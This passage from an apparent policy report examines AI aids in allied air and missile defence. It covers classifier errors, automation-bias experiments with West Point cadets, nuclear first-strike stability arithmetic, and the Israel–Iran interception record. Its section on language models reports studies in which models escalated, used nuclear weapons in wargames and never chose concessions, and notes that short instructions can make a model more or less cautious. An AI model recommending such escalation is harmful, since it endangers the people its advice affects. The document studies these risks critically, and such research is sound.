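Such mistakes also happen within one country's forces, which share training, rules and equipment far more fully than most allies do. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. On 4 December 2026 an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Slayton (2026) points out in *F-16 that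 crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

### How learned classifiers fail

A classifier is software that sorts objects into categories, such as "missile", "drone" and "friendly aircraft". Like other machine-learning models, a trained classifier tends to do badly on inputs unlike its training data, such as a new type of missile, an aircraft with a damaged transponder, or sunlight from an unusual angle. An alliance adds more unfamiliar inputs. A model trained on data from American radars and aircraft might be less accurate when a partner connects a different radar or flies a different fighter. An adversary could also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose.

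The rarity of real attacks limits testing as well as training. To be 95 per cent confident that a model detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, engineers would need to test it on about 300 realistic, independent attacks without a miss, because a model that detected exactly 99 per cent would pass that test about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). No state has records of 300 real nuclear attacks, so engineers must use simulations and test launches, which may leave out whatever would confuse the model in a war. Because data from quiet periods is plentiful, they can measure peacetime false alarms quite well, but they can't measure missed attacks or false alarms in a crisis nearly as well.

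Because real attacks are scarce, developers often train a model on many more examples of them than it would meet in service, which can create false confidence. A model as accurate as the satellite system above, trained on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 quiet periods, would give an alarm in 990 of the attacks and one of the quiet periods, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Unless engineers correct for the higher share of attacks in training, the screen might show "99.9% attack" in service when the true chance is 9 per cent. To make that correction, they need to know how often attacks happen, and nobody knows that for a nuclear attack.

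A high score can also come from a poor match. Many classifiers give each category a raw score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, "missile" and "aircraft", a common formula is:

percentage for missile = 100 × e^m / (e^m + e^a)

Here m and a are the raw scores for "missile" and "aircraft", and e is about 2.718. Scores of 6 and 2 give 98 per cent for "missile", and so do scores of −2 and −6, because only the difference between the two scores matters. An object that resembles neither category can therefore appear on the screen as a near-certain missile. Engineers can add an "unknown" category or a separate test for unfamiliar objects, but either one also needs testing.

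Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) looked for hazards in AI aids for air and missile defence in their US Naval Postgraduate School project, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They warned that faulty, old or meaningless training data could make an aid useless, and that an aid might choose the wrong action when another aid disagreed with it. They reasoned through scenarios and did not measure how often real systems fail.

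When allies use two national models with independent errors, one can expose the other's mistake, but officers may have only three minutes to work out which is right. A single shared model avoids these disagreements but also removes the check. Independent models are probably worth the delay for a warning of nuclear attack, where a false alarm could be catastrophic and no single interceptor launch depends on the answer, but the choice is harder for a battery under fire.

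Mistaken shots at friendly aircraft are the errors AI has the best chance of reducing. Air forces fly thousands of missions and can confirm each aircraft's identity afterwards, which gives engineers real examples for training and testing. Allies would have to pool those records and include flights where a transponder failed or a pilot strayed from the planned route, because a model is most likely to get those wrong.

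## Do people check a machine's advice under time pressure?

Even an accurate classifier will sometimes be wrong, so armed forces rely on officers to catch its mistakes. Officers can trust the machine too much (automation bias), as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado. They can trust it too little (algorithm aversion), rejecting its advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

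In experiments, most people stick to their first answer, and military cadets follow wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. But these experiments used pictures of aircraft, not a working air defence system.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, taken from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could identify the aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

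Participants completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In the timed rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

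In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent, including rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

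The gap between cadets and the public is large, but its cause is unclear. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against the public's 52 per cent. But neither skill at the task nor knowledge of AI explained the gap in the statistical model, so it may come from military training or from the kind of person West Point admits. The public also took the survey three years earlier, in 2022, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

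Cadets paid more attention than the public did to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This habit is useful in missile defence because an officer can know a learned model's test record beforehand but cannot inspect the model in three minutes.

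The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so people must have kept their own answer roughly nine times in ten when the AI was right. Many had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers note that keeping an answer may show confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

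### When it makes sense to switch

Whether a person should give way to a machine depends on how often each of them is right. Suppose an officer is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is a friend or an enemy, the chance that the aid is right is:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice. At that accuracy, if the aid is right half the time, as it was in the experiment, it is right in only 23 per cent of disagreements, so the cadets were sensible to keep their own answers. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, it is right in 97 per cent of disagreements, and an equally accurate officer who always kept their own answer would be wrong in nearly all of them.

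Scepticism was therefore more useful in the experiment than it would be with a good air defence system. However, officers get used to agreeing with a reliable aid and may miss the rare case in which it labels an airliner as a missile. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

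### Experience with AI and confidence in it

The West Point experiment repeated one from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. On average, their participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations.

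Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, general familiarity and practical experience. People with the lowest scores switched after 20 per cent of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. The pattern fits their expectation, but the effect is modest, since the rise from the lowest scores to the peak is one extra switch in every 20 recommendations.

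Switching was sometimes the right choice, because some of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice better, with accuracy rising with background from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that training should teach officers when an aid is likely to fail, because general encouragement to trust or distrust it would not help them tell good advice from bad.

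Confidence also affected how often people switched answers. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as well tested had more influence on people who already trusted AI in general. When both advisers were described as well tested, participants followed the human more often, but when both were described as still in testing, they followed the AI more often.

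Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. The harder rounds allowed less time and also hid more of the aircraft. The share of answers changed by AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points higher in those rounds, but either the shorter time or the hidden aircraft could be the reason. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects very short timelines to give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. That is plausible, but these results cannot confirm it.

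Participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An air defence crew often sees the computer's label first, which may make an independent judgement harder. The experiments could not measure what happens when software fails to flag a threat and nobody looks for it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers studying language models as advisers have mostly examined what the models recommend, not whether people check the advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a simulated crisis. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only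 one not trained on human feedback. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the result now matters mainly as the start of this line of research.

A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple measures could make a model less aggressive in a version of the same game. They ran each treatment ten times on a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored its actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, cut the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. A short instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. A short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

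Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. They did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave way on everything would have scored very well. And if a few dozen words can make a model more cautious, other wording can probably make it less cautious. In an alliance, whoever writes the model's standing instructions would influence the advice every member receives.

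Newer models can also be aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could bluff. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of nuclear escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on or near a battlefield.

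| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games without choosing it. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and in both games this moved an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. But no model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Jacobs gives the study's widely circulated figure of 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, whereas Payne's text gives it as the share in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts.

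Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. However, a deadline in this simulation was a final turn, after which the side that was behind would lose, and the models had just as long to compute each move. The result is therefore better evidence about a leader facing defeat than about an officer with three minutes to decide. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the others, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the change.

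The rules of the game may explain part of this aggression. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players make any move in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the goals written into a game matter more. But they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

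*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, used short scenarios instead of long games. It gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

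The models' inconsistency is more worrying for decision support. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer each time for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a clear recommendation, with no sign that asking again might reverse it.

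The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses for comparison, so they could not say whether any of these rates was too high. Scale AI built the test with CSIS, and its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

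### What carries over to missile defence

These simulations are a poor guide to software that matches interceptors to targets. That software works with tracks, flight times and the number of interceptors left, and people set its goal in advance. Engineers can test it in thousands of simulated attacks and count how many missiles get through. Its task doesn't involve bluffing an opponent or protecting a reputation, so a language model's readiness to make threats has no obvious equivalent in it. It is more likely to make mistakes because a track is mislabelled or priorities are poorly chosen. The aircraft experiments are more relevant, because an officer approving a launch also has to decide quickly whether to accept a machine's label.

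The simulations are more relevant to tools that advise leaders on how to respond to an attack. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish battlefield decisions about targets from a government's decision to go to war, and argue that researchers have neglected the second. After an attack, leaders might ask whether to bomb the launchers, raise the alert level of their forces or wait. These questions have no agreed right answer, and a language model could easily draft the options. Its advice might change with the wording of its instructions, or from one request to the next, as models' advice did in the tests.

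The rates of nuclear use carry over less well. In Payne's games the models acted as the leaders, so nobody could reject their choices. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of answers that did not include consulting an ally or asking for more information. When they repeated some of the crisis questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives the models proposed often combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

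None of these simulations measured whether a human leader would follow the advice. Erskine and Miller expect fluent language to make people too trusting, because it makes the software seem to have weighed the evidence and reached a judgement. They argue for this but did not test it experimentally. If they are right, the problem could also affect interception. An officer might question a bare label of "hostile", but find it more convincing when a language model adds a well-written explanation.

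### Reactions to an automated nuclear threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied how people react when an adversary hands a nuclear decision to a machine. Their British participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to attack its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first saw a vague threat, then an explicit nuclear one. In one version of the explicit threat, President Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russian warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

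| Participants | Did AI control make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% when Putin kept control |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39% against 38.5%) | Yes; support for defying it was about 9 points lower |

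The second and third groups saw milder wording that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. The members of parliament may have been less certain about how an automated system would behave, which could explain why they became more cautious but did not think nuclear use more likely. Unlike the public, they also saw no significantly greater risk of an accident under AI control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing of such a system.

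Nobody in these experiments received a machine's advice, so the results do not show whether politicians would check it. But they are a reason for caution about using public surveys to predict how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. This concern applies less to the aircraft task, because junior personnel identify aircraft and the work depends less on political experience.

### Advice from an ally's system

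None of these experiments varied the adviser's nationality. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in several allied countries, but described the adviser to all of them simply as a member of their team. The DASH trials included Canadian and British officers, but without published error rates they cannot show whether the adviser's nationality matters. The effect of knowing that advice comes from an ally therefore has to be inferred from other results.

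An ally's system could make officers more likely to accept wrong advice. Participants switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, where a hidden feature could make it impossible to check the advice against the picture. An officer whose ally has withheld the data behind a "hostile" label would have similar trouble checking it. People with less skill at the task also relied more on the AI, so a partner whose crews had trained less on the shared system might depend on it more. Refusing the advice could also harm relations with the ally, a risk that no participant in these experiments faced.

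Distrust could have the opposite effect. An officer who suspects that an ally tuned its software to protect its own bases may reject a correct warning. Good test results might help, since the cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser. But the cadets had only a one-sentence description, and an officer may likewise have only the ally's word or results from tests on another country's radars.

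Language models could also give allied governments conflicting advice. Suppose two governments ask the same model the same question, using the same data, and it recommends a military threat in 70 per cent of runs and restraint in the rest. Their advice would conflict 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and they might mistake this for a real difference of judgement. The advice could differ more if each government told the model which country it was advising.

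Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether officers follow wrong advice more often when they think it comes from an ally's system. They could give air defence officers the same task and advice, but tell half that the advice came from their own country's system and half that it came from an ally's. Suppose attributing the advice to an ally raised the rate at which officers followed wrong advice from 8 to 16 per cent. Researchers would need about 255 rounds of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Fifty-one officers per group could complete five such rounds each, though the study would need somewhat more officers because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Some officers should see the machine's advice before they answer, as they often would in a real battery.

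## Does better interception make a first strike more or less tempting?

A missile defence that works well can make a crisis less stable, even if officers and software make no mistakes. A state that can stop most incoming missiles has less to fear from starting a war, so its adversary may decide to strike first. But a government whose cities survive an attack is under less pressure to retaliate. Which effect matters more depends largely on how many missiles the defence has to stop.

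### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would gladly let him, but each knows the other might shoot out of fear. Schelling asked whether two rational sides could end up in a war this way. A small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side reacted to what the other feared.

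RAND analysts later tried to judge this danger from the weapons on each side. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. This is narrower than crisis stability, which also depends on leaders' moods and misunderstandings. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons might make a first strike more likely, because the types of weapons and where they are based matter more than the total.

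### A worked example

State B has 100 nuclear warheads, and a first strike by State A would destroy 80 of them. A has 60 interceptors and fires four at each warhead, so it can stop 15. Allied radars and better assignment software then let A fire only three at each warhead, so it can stop 20. The table shows how many warheads would hit A.

| A's defence | A strikes first | A waits and B attacks with everything | B launches a limited attack of 10 | Fear of attack at which striking first costs A less |
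|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| Stops 15 | 5 | 85 | 0 | 6% |
| Stops 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | Any fear at all |

The last column comes from a simple comparison. Suppose A puts the chance that B is about to attack at p. Striking first costs A a certain number of hits, F. Waiting costs W hits if B attacks and none if it doesn't. Striking first therefore means fewer expected hits when:

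F < p × W, which is the same as p > F / W

With no defence, striking first would reduce A's expected losses only if A thought an attack at least 20 per cent likely (20/100). With a defence that stops 15, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent (5/85). Real leaders have many other reasons not to start a nuclear war, so their thresholds would be far higher, but the defence still lowers them.

Schelling's multiplier could start this way. Suppose A thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that B will attack. B sees that A's defence could now absorb most of B's retaliation, so B prepares to launch sooner. A notices the preparations and raises its estimate to 7 per cent. Without a defence, 7 per cent would be well below the threshold, but with one that stops 15 it is just above.

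The example assumes that A knows where B's warheads are, that B does not retaliate until A's strike has landed, and that each missile carries one warhead. It also assumes that the defence stops a fixed number of warheads however large the attack, and that B does not destroy A's radars first. Every hit counts as equally bad, and A cares only about its own losses.

A leader deciding whether to start a war would probably pay more attention to the 20, 5 or 0 hits that A would still suffer after striking first than to the 80 hits that striking first avoids in every row. If leaders cared only about that difference of 80, the defence would change nothing.

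The estimate of zero hits is also too low. If each interceptor hits 55 per cent of the time, as American ones have in tests, and misses are independent, four interceptors stop a warhead 96 per cent of the time. Three can match this only if each one's chance of hitting rises to about 66 per cent. Even then, A would stop all 20 surviving warheads only 43 per cent of the time (0.96^20, using the unrounded figure), so a leader who trusted the estimate would more likely than not take at least one nuclear hit.

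The limited attack is easier to stop because A can fire six interceptors at each of the ten warheads. At the 55 per cent rate, it would stop all ten about 92 per cent of the time. With fewer interceptors per warhead, it would do much worse. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, calculate that if a defence stops each missile 85 per cent of the time, at least one of ten will get through in 80 per cent of attacks. To cut that risk to 10 per cent, the defence would have to stop each missile 99 per cent of the time, or 99.8 per cent of the time against fifty missiles.

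The example therefore shows that missile defence can have two different effects. In a war between large nuclear powers, even a modest defence can weaken deterrence, because it only has to intercept the few warheads that survive a first strike. After a small attack, the same defence can leave A with no damage to avenge.

### When B adds warheads or decoys

B would change its forces in response to A's better defence. In the next table, A's defence still stops 20 objects, but B's forces vary. A cannot tell decoys from warheads, so it divides its interceptors evenly among them.

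| B's response | A strikes first | A waits | Limited attack of 10 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 0 | Any fear at all |
| 125 warheads | 5 | 105 | 0 | 5% |
| 200 warheads | 20 | 180 | 0 | 11% |
| 100 warheads, one decoy each | 10 | 90 | 0 | 11% |
| 100 warheads, four decoys each | 16 | 96 | 6 | 17% |

B needs 25 more warheads to cancel the five extra interceptions that A gained from allied data and software, because A's first strike would destroy four out of every five warheads. B could get the same result with five warheads that A cannot find, such as on submarines. This fits the finding by Kent and colleagues that basing matters more than numbers. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) also started from the number of missiles that must survive an attack, and warned that this can reverse the usual conclusions about disarmament.

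Adding warheads restores B's ability to retaliate but makes a war much worse. With 200 warheads, B lands 180 hits on A if A waits, compared with 100 before A built any defence. Decoys avoid that problem and are probably cheaper. Fetter and Wright argue that any country able to build long-range missiles can also build lightweight decoys. Four decoys per warhead would restore most of B's retaliation and let six warheads through even in the limited attack.

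Cost has long favoured the attacker. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls a study he led as an Air Force brigadier general. It examined everything that might limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters, and concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures with a larger attack that cost less than they did.

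B could also launch its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before A's warheads arrived. A would then face all 100 and suffer 80 hits, so B would need no new weapons. But B would be relying on its own early warning, and a single false alarm could start a war.

### Defending cities and defending weapons

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) applied RAND's method to the two superpowers. They concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. But they thought there might be a level of defence that could stop accidental or unauthorised launches, or an attack by a third country, without undermining stability. The first phase of the American system then under discussion seemed to exceed that level.

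Supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, an earlier plan for a national shield, blamed instability on the lack of defences. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that unprotected land-based missiles invite attack and that burying them in concrete is expensive and less effective than defending them. The example supports part of this argument. If defences at B's missile sites saved 30 of the 80 warheads that A would otherwise destroy, 50 would survive. An undefended A would then suffer 50 hits after striking first, and its threshold would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Defending weapons and defending cities therefore have opposite effects, and a national shield does some of both.

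NIPP (2022), the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, objects to treating vulnerability as a goal. It says American officials first regarded the exposure of their cities as inevitable, then came to call it useful and preserved it through the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The objection has some force, because a defence that could stop all 100 of B's warheads would remove both A's fear of attack and its reason to strike first. But any state building a complete defence would have to pass through the most worrying stage of partial defence, when it could stop the warheads that survive a first strike but not a full attack. Kent and Thaler thought both sides would need effective bomber forces throughout such a transition, since missile defences do not stop bombers.

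### Did interception buy time between Israel and Iran?

The best evidence that interception eases the pressure to retaliate comes from Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Fetter and Wright estimate that 50 to 70 ballistic missiles threatened Israel and that nine or ten got through, an interception rate of 80 to 87 per cent. This is somewhat higher than the American Physical Society's estimate. President Biden reportedly told Israel's prime minister to "take the win" (Bermant, 2026, *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*). CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In* says the administration lobbied to keep Israel's response small. Israel's strike on 19 April hit air defences that protected Iran's nuclear programme and caused no civilian casualties, according to the Washington Institute's *How Sustainable Are Defense and Deterrence Methods*.

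Washington would have found it much harder to win support for restraint if a missile had hit an apartment block. A defence can also remove an attacked state's need to hunt for launchers. Fetter and Wright note that in the 1991 Gulf War, planners diverted up to a third of the air campaign's scheduled missions to the search for Iraqi Scuds.

Besides interception, the damage was also light because Iran aimed at bases away from cities, its missiles often missed by about a kilometre, and people had time to take shelter. In October 2024 Iran fired about 181 more missiles, and at least 32 of them hit Nevatim air base. Israel may have limited its defence of the base to save interceptors for Tel Aviv. The base stayed open, which suggests that large numbers of conventional warheads can hit a military target without forcing a drastic response, though nuclear warheads could not.

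Israel used the time partly to calm things down, but *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), argues that it also spent more than a year preparing for war by wearing down Iran's air defences. In April 2024 Israel hit the radar of an advanced S-300 battery near Isfahan. Anonymous officials said the October strikes destroyed the remaining S-300 units, but FPRI found little hard evidence for this. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

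Bermant thinks Israel's own missile defences made that decision easier, because its leaders expected to survive Iran's retaliation with manageable losses. The losses were still higher than in 2024. Even a good interception rate lets many missiles through when the attack is large. Iran launched 500 to 550 missiles and Israel reportedly intercepted about 90 per cent, according to NIPP (2025), but 36 exploded in populated areas and killed 28 people. Bermant gives slightly different figures, with 86 per cent intercepted and at least 33 people killed.

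Bermant's article appeared in *Foreign Policy* on 9 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran less than three weeks later. The timing fits the argument that missile defences embolden the states that have them, but doesn't prove it. Iran's nuclear programme gave both countries a separate motive, and its damaged air defences made the attack easier regardless of how well Israel could intercept missiles. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute at NUS, offers a broader explanation, in which each confrontation made the consequences of attacking Iran look more manageable. Interception probably contributed to that impression.

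The case that interception buys time is therefore strong for April 2024 but weaker afterwards. Israel and Iran did not fight a full war for about another 14 months, and diplomats could have used that time differently. But a government can overlook one failed attack more easily than weeks of attacks, and in 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly struck Iran even though coalition defences were stopping large numbers of missiles and drones.

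### Do strong defences invite symbolic attacks?

A reliable defence might also encourage attacks by making them look harmless. *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation* (Tallis, 2025), published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* on 24 November 2025, appears to be the earliest published version of this argument. Tallis calls the behaviour "performative aggression". A state launches a visible attack that it expects the defender to stop, satisfies its supporters at home and hopes to avoid a serious response.

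In a game of chicken, both sides know they are risking disaster, but in bumper cars neither expects much damage, so one may be tempted to test the limits. Tallis puts Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel and its June 2025 attack on the American base at Al Udeid in Qatar in the bumper-car category. Iran signalled both beforehand, and neither killed anyone. Iran's October 2024 attack and its salvoes during the June 2025 war belong in the chicken category.

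The argument depends on whether the attacks are repeated. After a single symbolic attack, the defender can treat its interception as a success and stop. If such attacks become routine, successful interception makes severe punishment look disproportionate, so the defender loses some ability to deter the next attack. Tallis also argues that this pattern might not last, because an attacker whose missiles keep failing may start to look weak, and the defender may conclude that it can safely escalate.

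Analysts disagree about whether Iran meant the April attack to fail. Kasapoğlu, in *Iran-Israel Update*, says it was not merely symbolic, because Iran used the slow drones to saturate and distract Israel's defences before the ballistic missiles arrived. The Washington Institute also called it "no mere demonstration". Iran gave advance notice and chose remote targets, which suggests restraint, but it fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, which suggests that it wanted at least some to get through. Both could be true if Iran wanted to damage air bases without killing many civilians.

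Iran's next attack on Israel, in October, doesn't fit the idea of a repeated symbolic game very well. Iran used no slow drones and relied more on newer missiles, as if it wanted a better result. The attack on Al Udeid is a better example, because it was small and followed an American bombing raid that Iran could not easily ignore.

Repeated attacks can also have practical rather than symbolic value. An attack that hits nothing may still make the next one more effective by using up interceptors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Missile Defense* warns that a defender can run out of interceptors faster than the attacker runs out of missiles. According to Fetter and Wright, Iran can probably build a medium-range missile for less than $1 million, while two Arrow interceptors, Israel's main defence against such missiles, cost $4 million to $8 million.

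### Golden Dome's first stage

Golden Dome's 2028 stage is meant to deter the "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" that General Guetlein described. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* explains that a decapitation strike is meant to kill leaders, or cut them off, before they can order a response. "Coercive" suggests that an adversary might also threaten such a strike to get its way.

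The two aims call for different equipment. North Korea, the most likely "rogue nation", would probably attack with intercontinental missiles. The interceptors in Alaska and California are designed to stop such missiles, but only about nine to eleven at a time. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites a US intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 of them by 2035. The existing interceptors could therefore help against a few missiles in 2028, but not against most of the arsenal projected for 2035, especially if it included decoys.

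A decapitation strike would more likely come from a submarine near the coast, or from low-flying cruise missiles, because it depends on surprise. Patriot and THAAD batteries around Washington could stop some missiles near their targets if crews received a usable track within a few minutes. In April 2026 Marc Berkowitz, a US assistant defence secretary, told senators that the country had only a single-layer ground-based system designed for small North Korean attacks, and no defence against hypersonic weapons or cruise missiles, according to Asia Today's *美 국방부 차관보 “北 ICBM 본토 타격 능력”…골든돔으로 방어 체계 전환*. Protecting the capital against a surprise attack by Russia or China is therefore the harder half of the 2028 goal.

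It may also be the more stabilising half. Protecting the president and the nuclear commanders helps the United States retaliate, much as defending missile sites did for State B. If an adversary cannot expect to prevent retaliation by killing a few people in Washington, it gains less by striking first. American leaders would also be under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

The first stage is too small to block Russian or Chinese retaliation. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia has 330 intercontinental and 192 submarine-launched missiles, and China has 460 intercontinental missiles. If an American first strike destroyed 80 per cent of either country's missiles, which is very optimistic for those on submarines, about 104 Russian or 92 Chinese missiles would remain, and many Russian missiles carry several warheads. The first stage is therefore closer to the limited defence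 that Kent and Thaler thought might be safe. But Moscow and Beijing will also judge it by the larger system due in 2035. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that a full Golden Dome could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), the retired general Daniel Karbler imagines an adversary firing one "rogue shot" at the United States to test its resolve, perhaps while China prepares to invade Taiwan. If the defence stopped it, the president would have more time to think and less reason to respond with nuclear weapons. But an adversary that expected an interception might be more tempted to fire, as Tallis's argument implies. That adversary would be taking a far bigger risk than Iran took in 2024, since Washington could not rule out that the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

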